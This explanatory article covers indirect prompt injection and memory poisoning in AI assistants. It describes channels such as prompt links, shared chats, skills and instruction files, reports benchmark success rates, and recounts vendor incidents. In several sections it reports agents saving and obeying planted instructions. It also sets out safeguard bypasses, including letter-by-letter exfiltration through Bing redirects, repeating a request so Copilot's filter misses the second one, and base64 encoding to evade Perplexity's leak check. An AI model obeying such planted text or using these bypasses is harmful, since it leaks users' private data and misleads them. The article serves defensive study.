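# Shared Links and External Content as Carriers of Persistent State and Injected Instructions in Language Model Applications

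## How outside text enters a language model and outlasts a conversation

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. A language model application, such as ChatGPT or a coding assistant, gathers the text, sends it to the model and shows the reply to a user. Many applications also act on the reply by running a web search, sending an email or changing a file. Much of the text sent to the model comes from people other than the user. An assistant that summarises a web page reads what the owner of the page wrote, and one that sorts a mailbox reads what strangers sent. Applications also save some of this text and supply it to the model again weeks or months later. Someone who controls a web page can therefore influence the answers a user receives, sometimes long after the user has closed the page.

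The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls the program around the model a harness. The harness builds the prompt, calls outside tools and manages state, the information that has to carry over from one step to the next. An agent is a model plus a harness that runs it in a loop, without a person guiding each step. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything that looks like memory comes from the harness.

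### The context window

A language model's answer can draw on what the model learned in training and on its context window, which is the text it can read at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's developer documentation defines the window as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, including the input, the output and any intermediate reasoning. Anthropic's current flagship Claude models can hold up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to the company's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

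A model retains nothing from one request to the next. In OpenAI's example, a developer who wants the model to deliver the next line of a knock-knock joke has to send the earlier lines again. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes the same cycle in coding assistants. On each turn, the application sends the model the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools and the complete message history, including tool results that nobody will refer to again. The model processes all of it and generates a reply, which the application adds to the history for the next turn. OpenAI also lets the developer send an identifier for the previous reply instead of the history, which OpenAI's servers then fill in. The model still has to process the earlier conversation, and OpenAI bills every earlier token in the chain as input each time.

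An instance is one running copy of a model or agent, with its own context window. Instances of the same model share their training, but text in one instance's window reaches another's only if a program copies it there.

When a conversation outgrows the context window, many applications use compaction, which replaces the long history with a shorter summary. In Anthropic's account, the application holds back the user's next message, asks the model to summarise everything so far, replaces the history with the summary and then delivers the message. The summary can omit details such as where a statement came from, so a claim from a web page may remain without its source after the page itself has gone.

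### Instructions and data in the same place

The context window may already hold a system prompt, tool descriptions, project files and notes from earlier sessions when the user's first message arrives. Applications add web pages and emails as the work goes on. They usually label these parts, but the labels are also text in the same window, and no hard barrier separates passages the model should obey from passages it should only summarise.

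Early work on prompt injection dealt with users who typed text to override an application's own instructions. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone other than the user places instructions in content that a model will read on the user's behalf. The payload is the text that the attacker plants to produce a chosen effect. It can reach the model through a web page retrieved by a search or through an email, or the attacker can trick a user into pasting it. A short payload can also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

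Greshake and colleagues tested planted instructions on their own chat application, which ran on OpenAI models including GPT-4 and had mock tools for search, email and note-keeping. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, through a browser sidebar that let the model read whatever page the user had open. Instructions hidden in parts of a page that a browser does not display steered the model. Some prompts that Bing's filters blocked when a user typed them got through when placed on a page, and in most cases the model kept following the planted instructions for the rest of the conversation. Code completion was harder to attack, because a payload in a software package worked in small examples but was much less effective in larger applications. The paper demonstrates these attacks without reporting success rates, and newer systems have long since replaced the ones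 it tested. Its lasting contribution is the observation that retrieval lets outsiders put text into the model's context window. Isolation defences, which keep untrusted content away from the instructions, stores or tools it could affect, start from that observation.

In one demonstration, an injected instruction outlasted the conversation. Greshake and colleagues gave their GPT-4 application a simple store where it could write and read notes. In the first session, a payload caused the model to save part of that payload as a note. They then reset the application, and it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation in its notes. This brought the planted text back into the context window, and the model resumed talking like a pirate, as the text instructed.

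### Persistent memory, step by step

The note store in that experiment was a mock-up. Assistants now ship with persistent memory, which is text that an application saves in one session and supplies to the model in later ones, usually without a request from the user. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe it with four symbols. M is the memory store. W is the writer, the mechanism that decides what to save. R is the retriever, which picks out saved text for a new session, and G is the generator, the model that writes the answer. A user's input U has two parts, the request q and any attached or linked material d, so U = (q, d). After a session the store becomes

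M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

which is the old store plus whatever the writer added. When the user comes back with a new input U′, the answer y is

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)).

For example, a user states a harmless preference on Tuesday: "I'm vegetarian. Where can I eat near the station tonight?" There is no attachment, so d is empty. The writer W saves the lasting fact, "the user is vegetarian", and leaves out the station. On Thursday the user opens a new conversation, whose window contains nothing from Tuesday, and asks for a week of packed lunches. The retriever R finds the note, the harness places it in the window ahead of the request, and G proposes lunches without meat. The model has just read the preference in its window, although to the user the assistant appears to have remembered it.

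Products build W and R differently. In ChatGPT, the model can call a tool to save a memory. With Mem0, a separate memory manager, another process monitors the conversation and selects what to keep. Some retrievers return the few notes closest in meaning to the new request, some use a second model to choose, and others put every saved note in the window, so the vegetarian note would be present even when the user asks about tax forms. The equation for M′ is a simplification because it only adds memories. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that also revises ChatGPT's memories over time, for example by changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to the past tense after the trip.

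Now suppose that on Tuesday the user had asked for a summary of a restaurant review, and that the sentence about being vegetarian was in the review, so it was part of d and not q. If W saves it as a fact about the user, M′ holds the same note as before. The two equations do not distinguish these cases. To distinguish them, a system needs provenance, a record of where a piece of content came from and what it was derived from.

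Memory poisoning means causing false facts or unauthorised instructions to be saved in persistent memory. Pulipaka and colleagues assume an attacker who can tamper with the document d but cannot see or edit the memory M, does not know what else it contains, and is absent from every later session. The tampered document contains a payload, which is meant to make the writer W save a target memory. The payload and the target memory are different texts, and only the target memory needs to survive after W has acted on the payload.

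An attack of this kind must pass three stages: W saves the target (write), R returns it in a later session (retrieval), and G acts on it (use). All three must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each stage once the previous ones have succeeded. In a hypothetical case where W saves the text 90% of the time, R then returns it in 50% of relevant sessions, and G acts on it in 60% of those, the attack succeeds in 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 27% of cases. Pulipaka and colleagues found in experiments that each stage could succeed often in current models when the later request was close in subject to the planted memory.

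### The channels

A prompt link is a web address that opens an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Microsoft's security researchers list Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok among the assistants that accept one. The address contains the prompt, so whoever wrote the link also wrote what appears to be the user's message. In the notation above, the attacker controls q, and a defence that treats only attachments as untrusted will miss the injected prompt.

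A shared conversation is a chat that other people can open through a link and, in some products, continue. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, anyone with a link from a personal account can view the chat, while links from company workspaces open only for members of that workspace. A recipient who continues the chat gets a separate private copy, with the earlier messages as its history. DuckDuckGo's *Sharing Chats in Duck.ai* describes a similar feature whose links expire after 30 days.

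Several other channels are designed to carry instructions. Custom assistants package instructions with reference files and connections to outside services; ChatGPT's version is the custom GPT, which OpenAI is retiring in favour of plugins. A skill is a reusable workflow that can include instructions, examples and code. According to OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can apply an installed skill automatically when it seems helpful. OpenAI scans uploaded skills and blocks some, but also tells users to review the contents themselves. Programmers keep similar instructions in files named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md inside a code repository. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads the project's CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and teams share the file along with the code.

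Memory shared between users is the least familiar of these channels. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a research group. While one scientist runs crystallography experiments, the agent records the methods that worked in a shared "playbook". When a colleague later asks what the group has been doing, the agent's summary reveals the first scientist's unpublished research direction, even though nobody attacked the system. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a design that keeps reusable experience separate from each user's personal preferences, but its ethics statement still calls for consent and safeguards against unintended sharing.

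| Channel | Who can write to it | Which sessions read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt links | Anyone who can post or send a link | The session that opens when a user clicks | The prompt lasts as long as that conversation; the link can work again for the next person |
| Shared conversations | The person who shared the chat, and the authors of any outside text in it | Sessions of people who open the link and continue the chat | In ChatGPT, until the creator deletes the link, with no expiry date to set; recipients' copies remain (OpenAI) |
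| Custom assistants | The owner and anyone with editing rights | Every session with that assistant | Until the owner changes or removes it; standard retirement of custom GPTs falls on December 11, 2026 (OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*) |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and often people who post comments or reviews | Any session that fetches the page | As long as the page stays up |
| Shared files | Anyone with editing rights | Sessions of people who attach the file or connect the service that holds it | Until someone edits or deletes it |
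| Emails | Anyone who knows the address | Sessions with access to the recipient's mailbox | Until the recipient deletes the message |
| Instruction files in code repositories | Anyone whose changes the project accepts | Coding agents of everyone who works on the project | Every session until someone edits the file |
| Saved skills | The skill's creator, who may be an outsider if a user uploads it | Sessions of everyone who has installed it | Until someone deletes it |
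| Document collections that a model searches | Anyone who can add a document, or edit a source that the collection copies | Sessions whose questions match the document | Until someone removes the document from the collection |
| Memory shared between users | Any user whose sessions feed the store, and the authors of outside text in those sessions | Sessions of the other users | Until someone deletes the entry or the system revises it |

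More people can supply text than the second column suggests. A company may let only its own staff edit a document collection, but if a staff member adds a supplier's brochure, the supplier's text enters every session that retrieves it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent state, proposes that a write to a shared store may keep or narrow the set of people and agents an item can reach, but must never widen it silently. The survey adds that corrupt entries can spread despite safety checks on individual agents, because each agent accepts what the shared store returns.

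### When the source disappears

The last column of the table shows how long each source lasts. The effect of its text can end sooner or last much longer. Discussions of memory poisoning often conflate three situations that need different fixes.

Some outside text influences an assistant only during the session in which the assistant reads it. For example, an assistant sorting an inbox may open an email that contains injected instructions. Those instructions do not affect the next session unless the assistant opens the email again, but the damage may still be permanent if the assistant has already forwarded a confidential file.

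Other text affects the model each time a session rereads its source. For example, a bad line in a repository's instruction file affects every new session for every developer on the project, even though no memory feature has saved it. Correcting the file fixes the problem for new sessions that load the corrected version. Anthropic's Claude Code has a partial safeguard. The first time a project's instruction file pulls in files from outside the working directory, Claude Code lists them and asks for approval, to protect against files that other people commit to a shared project.

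Text saved to memory still enters later context windows after the owner takes down the source web page or the user deletes the chat. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that deleting a chat does not automatically delete a separate saved memory created from it. Deleting only the memory can also leave the information available, because ChatGPT can draw on old chats directly, so OpenAI advises users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where the information first appeared. Files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail can supply the same information again.

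A tester can distinguish these situations by starting a new session that does not open the source. If the effect is gone, the tester can restore access to the source and see whether the effect returns. If the effect continues after someone deletes the source, a copy exists somewhere.

The copy can persist outside any feature called "memory". A recipient who continues a shared ChatGPT conversation keeps the old messages even after the creator deletes the link. ChatGPT scheduled tasks shared by link also persist as copies. The link includes the task's full instructions and schedule, and a recipient who accepts it gets an independent task that runs on their own account with their own app permissions. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that passed goals to later agents through shared files when their memory tool was switched off. *Persistent Semantic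 Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) analyses a conversation buffer in LangChain, a library for building language model applications. A contaminated preference in the buffer reaches every later run that reads it, but whether it survives a restart depends on where the developer chose to store the buffer.

### Facts that mislead without commanding

Much of what these channels carry is state, such as a preference, a project description or the user's home town, rather than the commands that the word "injection" suggests. *Dreaming* groups instructions about how ChatGPT should respond, such as a request to stop bringing up a certain person, with personal constraints like being vegetarian and background facts like living near San Francisco. All of these change the model's answer, but only the request about the person tells the model what to do.

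A wrong fact in an assistant's memory can do harm even if it contains no instruction. *Dreaming* shows an assistant that recommends a flash trigger for an underwater camera because its memory holds the exact camera and housing. If the memory had named the wrong housing, the same reasoning would have led to a part that does not fit. A fact can also be true when the application saves it and become wrong later. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who has returned home asks for takeaway restaurants that are still open, and an assistant with a stale memory suggests restaurants in Singapore, where it is five in the morning.

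Inside the context window, a stored instruction works in much the same way as a stored fact, as text that makes some outputs more probable. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude treats CLAUDE.md files "as context, not enforced configuration", and directs developers who need to be certain an action is blocked to a separate mechanism that runs regardless of what the model decides.

Microsoft's definition of memory poisoning covers both unauthorised instructions and "facts". The distinction matters most to defenders, because a filter that searches for commands is unlikely to catch a false statement about the user's favourite brand of drink, an example from *Hidden in Memory*. Another example in the paper is a stored memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address. It is worded as a fact about the user, but an agent with access to files could follow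 it as a standing instruction.

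## Why agents store untrusted text

To poison a memory, an attacker must first get text past the writer, which decides what to save. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) try to explain why writers accept text from untrusted sources. As in the study by Pulipaka and colleagues, the attacker can plant text that the agent will read but cannot open the memory store. The attacker also cannot change the system prompt or send messages as the user, and does not know which model the agent runs on. They start with the paths by which agents write to memory.

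### Four paths into memory

Dash and colleagues distinguish four paths by what triggers the write and what decides its content.

When someone explicitly tells an agent to remember something, the agent saves it. The instruction determines both when the agent writes to memory and what it writes, because the model does not judge whether the statement is worth keeping. This is safe only if the instruction comes from the user.

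A standing policy is an instruction in the system prompt to save whatever seems relevant or important. Anything the agent reads during a task can then trigger a write to memory, and the model decides what fits the policy. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, works this way by default. According to the company's *Persistent Memory*, Hermes saves preferences, corrections and facts about the user's computer without being asked, and a background review can save more after the agent replies.

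Compaction here writes a summary to persistent memory, as well as to the current conversation, when the context window fills up or a session ends. The summary's content depends on the compaction prompt and on what the model keeps.

Finally, some agents save procedures for later use. After an agent completes a task, follows a new workflow, recovers from an error or is corrected by the user, it may write up the steps as a skill. The model decides whether the task is worth reusing and which steps to include. Later sessions follow those steps, so a bad skill can do more damage than a bad fact stored in memory.

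Dash and colleagues classify the same material differently depending on what triggered the write. If a user asks the agent to write up a finished task as a skill, that counts as an explicit instruction. If the agent does it unprompted, it counts as experience turned into procedure.

### Nine weaknesses in three layers

Each path is useful when the text comes from the user. Dash and colleagues list nine weaknesses that let an outsider use the same paths. They group these weaknesses by whether they lie in the model, the prompt or the architecture of the surrounding system.

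| Layer | Weakness | How an attacker uses it | Paths it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model does not separate instructions from data | A sentence in a document works as a command to save something | Explicit instruction |
| Model | The model cannot reliably tell which source a statement came from | A stranger's claim carries the same weight as the user's | Standing policy, compaction |
| Prompt | The policy on what to save is vague | Harmful text passes as "relevant" or "important" | Standing policy |
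| Prompt | The compaction prompt does not distinguish between sources | Planted text enters the summary along with the user's own words | Compaction |
| Architecture | Nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and the store | Harmful text goes straight into memory | Explicit instruction, standing policy, compaction |
| Architecture | All sources share one context window | Text from any source can influence what the model saves | Explicit instruction, standing policy, compaction |
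| Architecture | Outside text can bring on compaction | A long document fills the window while the payload is still in it | Compaction |
| Architecture | Nothing checks a new skill | A planted step becomes part of the procedure | Saved procedure |
| Architecture | The agent refines its own skills | Every run without an error counts as confirmation, and later revisions build on the planted step | Saved procedure |

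The nine causes overlap. As the paper acknowledges, the missing check on skills is the same problem as the missing check on memory entries, but skills are a more powerful kind of entry. The shared context window would also matter much less if models could keep track of sources. Sorting the causes by layer is still practical because different people can fix each layer. An application's developer can rewrite a vague policy in an afternoon, but only the model's developer can make the model better at attributing statements to their sources.

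The list comes from an analysis of how agents work. Dash and colleagues did not remove the weaknesses one at a time to see how much each contributes, so the table does not show which ones matter most.

Nous Research's documentation for Hermes, in a copy from November 2026, describes a scan that blocks new entries if they match known patterns of injection or credential theft. It also describes a setting, off by default, that holds every save for the user's approval. The pattern scan is likely to miss false facts.

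### Six kinds of attack

Dash and colleagues divide attacks by how visible the payload is. A strong-signal payload has features a classifier could find in the raw text, such as a command to remember something. A weak-signal payload looks like legitimate content, and the agent saves it because it seems worth saving. Many of their examples concern two-factor authentication, which adds a second check at login, such as a code sent to a phone.

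Three of the classes have strong signals. In explicit command insertion, a web page might contain an instruction to remember that the user prefers to skip the second login check, which the agent saves as the user's preference. Conditional command insertion makes the save depend on something the user is likely to say anyway. For example, a document contains an instruction to record a 90-day exemption from the login check if the user answers "yes" or "ok". The agent summarises the document and asks the user a question, and when the user says yes, it saves the exemption to memory. Salience-driven compaction poisoning relies on repetition, such as a document that states in several wordings that returning customers do not need the second check. The model treats repetition as a sign of importance, so it keeps the claim when it compacts the session.

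The weak-signal classes contain no request to save anything. In policy-conformant fact injection, a network manual states that staff normally re-enter their passwords at an attacker's address to stay connected, and the agent stores this as company policy. False precedent insertion imitates the agent's record of its own work. A file describes how someone successfully set up a data pipeline by fetching the configuration from the attacker's server, and the agent copies the method the next time it sets up a pipeline. In skill-procedure insertion, the attacker tries to get the harmful step into a saved skill. The paper's example uses almost the same fake log as the false precedent, so an attack's class depends partly on what the agent does with the text.

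Compaction poisoning is hard to classify as strong-signal or weak-signal. Dash and colleagues report the whole class as strong-signal, but their printed example of it contains no command, and the templates they used to generate test cases include weak versions in which the repeated claim blends into each section of a document.

### How often the attacks worked

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark called MPBench to measure these attacks. It has 3,240 attack cases, with 240 for skill-procedure insertion and 600 for each of the other five classes. The tasks cover files, web browsing, email, calendars, Slack, running code and using skills. The researchers ran the cases on Hermes and on OpenClaw, another open-source personal agent, with default settings and the model GPT-OSS-120B in both.

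Each case has two sessions. In the first, the agent carries out a task that involves reading the payload. The researchers then inspect the memory store, and a second language model judges whether any entry has the same meaning as the attacker's target. The attack success rate is the share of cases with such an entry, so it covers only the write stage. In the second session, the user asks a new question on a related subject, and the judge decides whether the agent's response reflects the planted entry. The retrieval success rate is the share of successful writes where the response reflects the entry, so it covers use as well as retrieval.

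Averaged over the two agents, attack success was 50.46% and retrieval success was 41.05%. Retrieval success covers only the attacks that succeeded at the write stage, so the share of all attacks that got through both sessions is the product of the two rates, which the table shows as "Both".

| Attack class | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: later effect, if written | OpenClaw: both | Hermes: written | Hermes: later effect, if written | Hermes: both |
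|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Compaction poisoning | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| Policy-conformant fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
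| Skill procedure | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |
| Average of classes | 34.25% | 17.40% | 5.3% | 66.67% | 64.70% | 42.7% |

The gap between the agents is much larger than in the headline averages. About 5% of attacks got through both sessions on OpenClaw, compared with more than 40% on Hermes. Both agents ran the same model, so the software around the model matters a great deal. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) also found large differences between memory systems, though they poisoned all five they tested.

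Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how freely each agent saves and retrieves notes. Hermes has a permissive policy on what to save, and it puts its saved notes into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a planted note reaches the model even if it is unrelated to the user's question. The OpenClaw version they tested looked up memories only when the model called a search tool. This explanation is plausible, but the two products also differ in many other ways. A better test would change only the write policy of a single agent.

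Nous Research's documentation describes 2,200 characters as a hard limit on the size of Hermes's notes file. A save that would exceed it returns an error, and the agent has to shorten or remove entries before trying again. The paper instead describes 2,200 characters as the point at which Hermes compacts its memory, and argues that attackers can easily reach this low threshold.

On OpenClaw, strong-signal attacks reached memory more often on average than weak-signal ones (44% against 20%), but explicit commands succeeded less often than false precedents. On Hermes, the averages were close, at 68% for strong-signal attacks and 65% for weak-signal ones, and plausible false facts reached memory more often than explicit commands. An agent with a permissive policy will apparently save a false fact without being told to. This matters for filtering because the prompt injection detectors tested on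 MPBench caught far fewer weak-signal payloads than strong-signal ones.

The paper acknowledges two main limitations. The tests used only one model, and others may behave differently. The researchers also placed emails, Slack messages and web pages next to the user's request, instead of delivering them through the agent's tools as in real use. They added a label and an instruction to treat this content as untrusted, which may have made the agents more careful than usual. However, the follow-up questions were always on a subject related to the planted entry, which made retrieval easier.

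The OpenClaw results may also be out of date. OpenClaw's current documentation describes a long-term memory file that loads at the start of a session, which removes the search step that may have protected the tested version. According to the same documentation, the agent does not automatically load memory files it has recorded as untrusted. The first change could make the agent more vulnerable and the second could make it less so, but MPBench did not measure either.

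### Prompt injection that waits in storage

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a similar account in the same month in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, which compares agents with websites. They use the term "cross-session stored prompt injection" for an attack in which hostile text enters an agent's lasting state in one session and changes its behaviour in another. Besides memory features, their definition of state includes instruction files, tool descriptions, and emails or shared documents that the agent can open with its tools.

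Dash and colleagues focus on how text gets into memory, while Xie and colleagues pay more attention to how it gets back into the context window. Instruction files and an agent's working memory load by default in every session. Archived memories and ordinary files load only if the agent searches for or opens them, so a payload there may go unused for months.

Xie and colleagues tested 162 hand-written cases in online shopping, travel booking and finance, using three models. In each case they sent the agent an attacker's message, started a new session with an empty context window but the same stored files and memories, and sent a normal request. They measured the write, retrieval and use stages separately. The attack passed all three stages in 42.0% of cases with GLM-5.1, 40.7% with MiniMax-M2.7 and 32.1% with GPT-5-mini. MiniMax-M2.7 saved the attacker's payload most often (86.4%, against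 64.2% for GLM-5.1), but GLM-5.1 was more likely to act on a payload once it was in the context window. With all three models, payloads stored where they would load automatically succeeded more often than those in archived memory.

The attacker's aim made the largest difference. False facts passed all three stages in 74% to 82% of cases, and every model gave the false answer every time the planted fact was in its context window. Attempts to make the agent favour a particular option succeeded in at most 11% of cases. In those tasks the user had stated requirements, such as a budget, and the models usually put them ahead of the planted preference. Attempts to make the agent do more or less than the user had asked succeeded in 19% to 41% of cases.

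Xie and colleagues also compared blunt commands with payloads worded as legitimate business directives. The disguised payloads succeeded more often overall with each model, mostly because the agents saved them more often. GLM-5.1, for example, saved 81.5% of disguised preferences and only 18.5% of blunt ones. Less conspicuous payloads did worse on average in the OpenClaw results, but that comparison was different. A business directive is still worded as something to follow, whereas a weak-signal payload in MPBench contains no direction and depends on the agent's own policy for saving.

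The studies also differ in how the payload reaches the agent. Xie and colleagues submitted it as a message to the agent, but the attacker in MPBench can only plant it in material that the agent reads. Xie and colleagues' results therefore apply most directly to attacks where the attacker controls the request itself, as with a prompt link, and less directly to a hostile paragraph in a long web page.

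### The comparison with cross-site scripting

In cross-site scripting, a website delivers an attacker's code to a visitor's browser, which runs it as if it were part of the site. In the reflected form, the code is typically in a link, and the site sends it straight back to the person who clicked. In the stored form, the site saves the code, for example in a comment, and serves it to later visitors. Xie and colleagues compare the move from ordinary to stored prompt injection with the move from reflected to stored scripting. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) independently draws the same parallel.

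The comparison captures the timing well, because in both cases the attacker plants something once and does not need to be present when it takes effect. The victim may have done nothing unusual that day, and checking only the latest input will not reveal the cause. Both attacks also exploit misplaced trust, since a browser trusts code that comes from the site and an agent treats its own memory as reliable. However, a stored script usually reaches other visitors, while a poisoned personal memory affects later sessions of the same user. Memory shared between users is closer to the website case, but Dash and colleagues leave it out of their study.

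The comparison is weaker when the payload returns, because a browser runs a working script the same way each time the page loads, while a model may ignore a planted instruction, follow it or remove it. Gadgil and colleagues placed payloads in the instruction and preference files of two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. One payload told the agent to install an old software package with known security flaws, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in nine of ten trials, but it never followed a rule that would have exposed the user's private login key. When it found a planted rule to recommend a particular credit card, it typically warned the user and offered to delete the rule, but did not change the file in the meantime. Claude Haiku 4.5 deleted that rule itself in some trials.

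Agents can also alter or move stored text. A website normally serves a saved script as the attacker wrote it, but a memory writer may reword the payload, and compaction may merge it with other text. In one of the Codex tests, GPT-5.2 did not install the flawed package but copied the installation instruction into AGENTS.md, which the agent trusts more than the file where the researchers had put it.

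Gadgil and colleagues report that outside content rarely caused the agents to overwrite their own memory files. They tried this only in early exploration and did not measure it systematically, so it is weak evidence against the high write rates for Hermes, but it suggests that those rates will not hold for every agent.

The biggest difference is that the standard fixes for SQL injection and cross-site scripting do not carry over to prompt injection. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In an SQL injection attack, text typed into a form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Fixes for cross-site scripting also separate code from data. A language model has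 no such separation to enforce, since it only predicts the next token from all the text before it.

David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone without those privileges tricks into using them. Developers can fix the flaw that makes this possible in conventional software, but David C argues that in a language model they can only reduce the risk, mainly by limiting what the model can do after it reads untrusted text.

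The comparison is also limited when the stored text is a false fact. Even if a model could separate instructions from data perfectly, an agent with a vague policy could save the false statement from the network manual and later send staff to the attacker's address. Preventing that requires a way to judge whether the source is reliable or the statement is true.

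## Demonstrations with prompt links and shared conversations

An outsider normally cannot type into someone else's assistant, but can do nearly the same thing by persuading that person to click a prompt link.

### How a prompt link works

A web address can carry extra values after a question mark, which the site reads when the page loads. Assistants that accept prompt links usually look for a value called q and put it in the message box. An address ending in "?q=What%20is%20the%20weather%20today%3F" opens the assistant with "What is the weather today?" already typed, where %20 stands for a space and %3F for the final question mark. Prompt links are useful for bookmarks and for buttons on other websites, and some companies use them for promotion.

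If the assistant waits for the user to press Enter, the user can read the prompt first and delete it. If the assistant sends the prompt automatically, the user decides only whether to click the link. In both cases the model receives the text as the user's own request, so it can't check the text against a separate request, as it can with instructions on a web page. The assistant also acts on the prompt in the user's signed-in session, with whatever memory and connected accounts that session can reach.

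ChatGPT used to send prompts contained in links without asking the user to confirm. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), an advisory from a security company, gives the example of a link that tells ChatGPT to answer only "yes" from then on and to save that rule in memory. The advisory says only that ChatGPT "may" carry out such instructions and doesn't show a saved memory entry. The link could also set which model answered and turn on web search. An attacker could put a longer payload on a web page and use the link to ask ChatGPT for a summary of that page.

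OpenAI took almost three months to fix this. Tenable reported the problem on April 15, 2025, and OpenAI announced on April 30 that a fix had reached everyone, but on May 6 Tenable found that it persisted. On July 11 OpenAI replied that it had added protections against automatic sending. These rely on a header that the browser sends with each request, which shows whether the request came from another website.

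### From a summarised page to a lasting leak

Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, lists seven flaws and attack techniques in ChatGPT, of which the prompt link is the simplest. The researchers did most of the work on GPT-4o. Several of the other techniques allow text from a web page to affect later turns and later conversations, even when the application tries to isolate the page.

Tenable concluded from its tests that ChatGPT passed web pages to a second model, which identified itself as SearchGPT and had no access to the user's memories or conversation. In one test, the user had a saved memory asking for emojis, but SearchGPT's replies contained none. This separation should have limited the damage, because a payload on a page could affect only a model without access to private data.

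However, SearchGPT's answer went back into the main conversation. Tenable put a payload in the comments under a blog post and asked ChatGPT to summarise the post. The payload made SearchGPT end its summary with another instruction, meant for ChatGPT. When the user sent a follow-up message, ChatGPT read the whole conversation and followed the instruction, which looked like part of its own earlier reply. Tenable calls this conversation injection. A display bug on ChatGPT's website hid the instruction by omitting certain text at the start of a code block, although the model could still read it.

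Tenable also needed a way to send data out of ChatGPT. When a chat displays an image, the browser sends a request to the server in the image's address, so the address can carry data to the server's owner. OpenAI checked addresses before showing them, but it always allowed bing.com, and Bing's search results use bing.com addresses that redirect to other sites. An attacker cannot add data to those addresses, so Tenable had Bing index one test page for each letter of the alphabet. ChatGPT could then spell out a private detail by displaying the matching addresses in order.

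In the memory technique, a payload made the leak persist by causing ChatGPT to save a false memory that the user wanted every reply to include such a leak. ChatGPT placed saved memories in its system prompt, so the false memory was present in every conversation without any search, and each new prompt from the user leaked more private information. All three stages of memory poisoning therefore succeeded in a commercial product. The leak still depended on the weak address check, so OpenAI could stop it by fixing the check, but the false memory would remain until someone deleted it.

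Tenable worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws and confirmed that several of the attacks still worked on GPT-5, the newer model at the time. The report shows GPT-5 versions of three of its four full attack chains, but only a GPT-4o version of the one that uses memory. It still lists the automatic sending of prompt links as a flaw and does not mention the July change, so it is unclear whether the researchers retested that flaw.

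### One-click attacks on Copilot and Comet

Other assistants had similar problems. *Reprompt* (2026), by the security company Varonis, showed that one click on a genuine Microsoft address ran a prompt in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. Copilot had safeguards against leaking data through web addresses. It usually required a reason before fetching an address and could remove sensitive details first. Varonis tested these safeguards with a dummy secret phrase and a prompt that told Copilot to do everything twice. Copilot removed the phrase from the first request but left it in the second, apparently because the safeguard covered only the first.

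The prompt in the link sent Copilot to the attacker's server, which replied with the next instruction. The server requested, in turn, the user's local time, their location, what Copilot had learned about them and a summary of their last conversation. Anyone who inspected the link would have seen only the first step. According to Varonis, the exchange continued even if the user closed the Copilot tab. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, did not have this flaw, but in June 2026 Varonis reported a similar attack, called SearchLeak, on its enterprise search.

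In Varonis' next report, *CoSnitch* (2026), the q value in a Copilot prompt link only filled in the message box, whereas in *Reprompt* it was enough to run a prompt. Copilot now sent the prompt automatically only when the address also contained a second, undocumented value. Microsoft may have changed the behaviour between the two sets of tests, though Varonis does not say so. The researchers learned about the second value by asking Copilot why automatic sending was impossible. Its explanations included the value's name and the protections that were supposed to disable it.

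The CoSnitch prompt made Copilot search a connected Gmail account and put what it found into a web address, which Copilot then fetched as if to summarise a page. The demonstration sent out the email address of the last person to email the user. In another test, Copilot retrieved an email that contained a password. Varonis also got a lasting instruction into Copilot's memory, but through a web page that Copilot summarised, not through the link itself.

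LayerX, a browser security company, demonstrated the CometJacking attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in assistant. Comet's prompt links could include a value naming a collection to search. If Comet did not recognise the name, the assistant read from the user's memory instead of searching the web. Perplexity had a check that blocked sensitive data from leaving directly, but it missed data that the assistant had first converted to base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. LayerX made links that copied a user's emails and calendar invitations to its own server. LayerX also suggests that an attacker could make the assistant send emails or search company drives, but does not report testing this.

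Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". That assessment is hard to reconcile with a link that copies someone's mailbox, and LayerX reports no further reasons for it.

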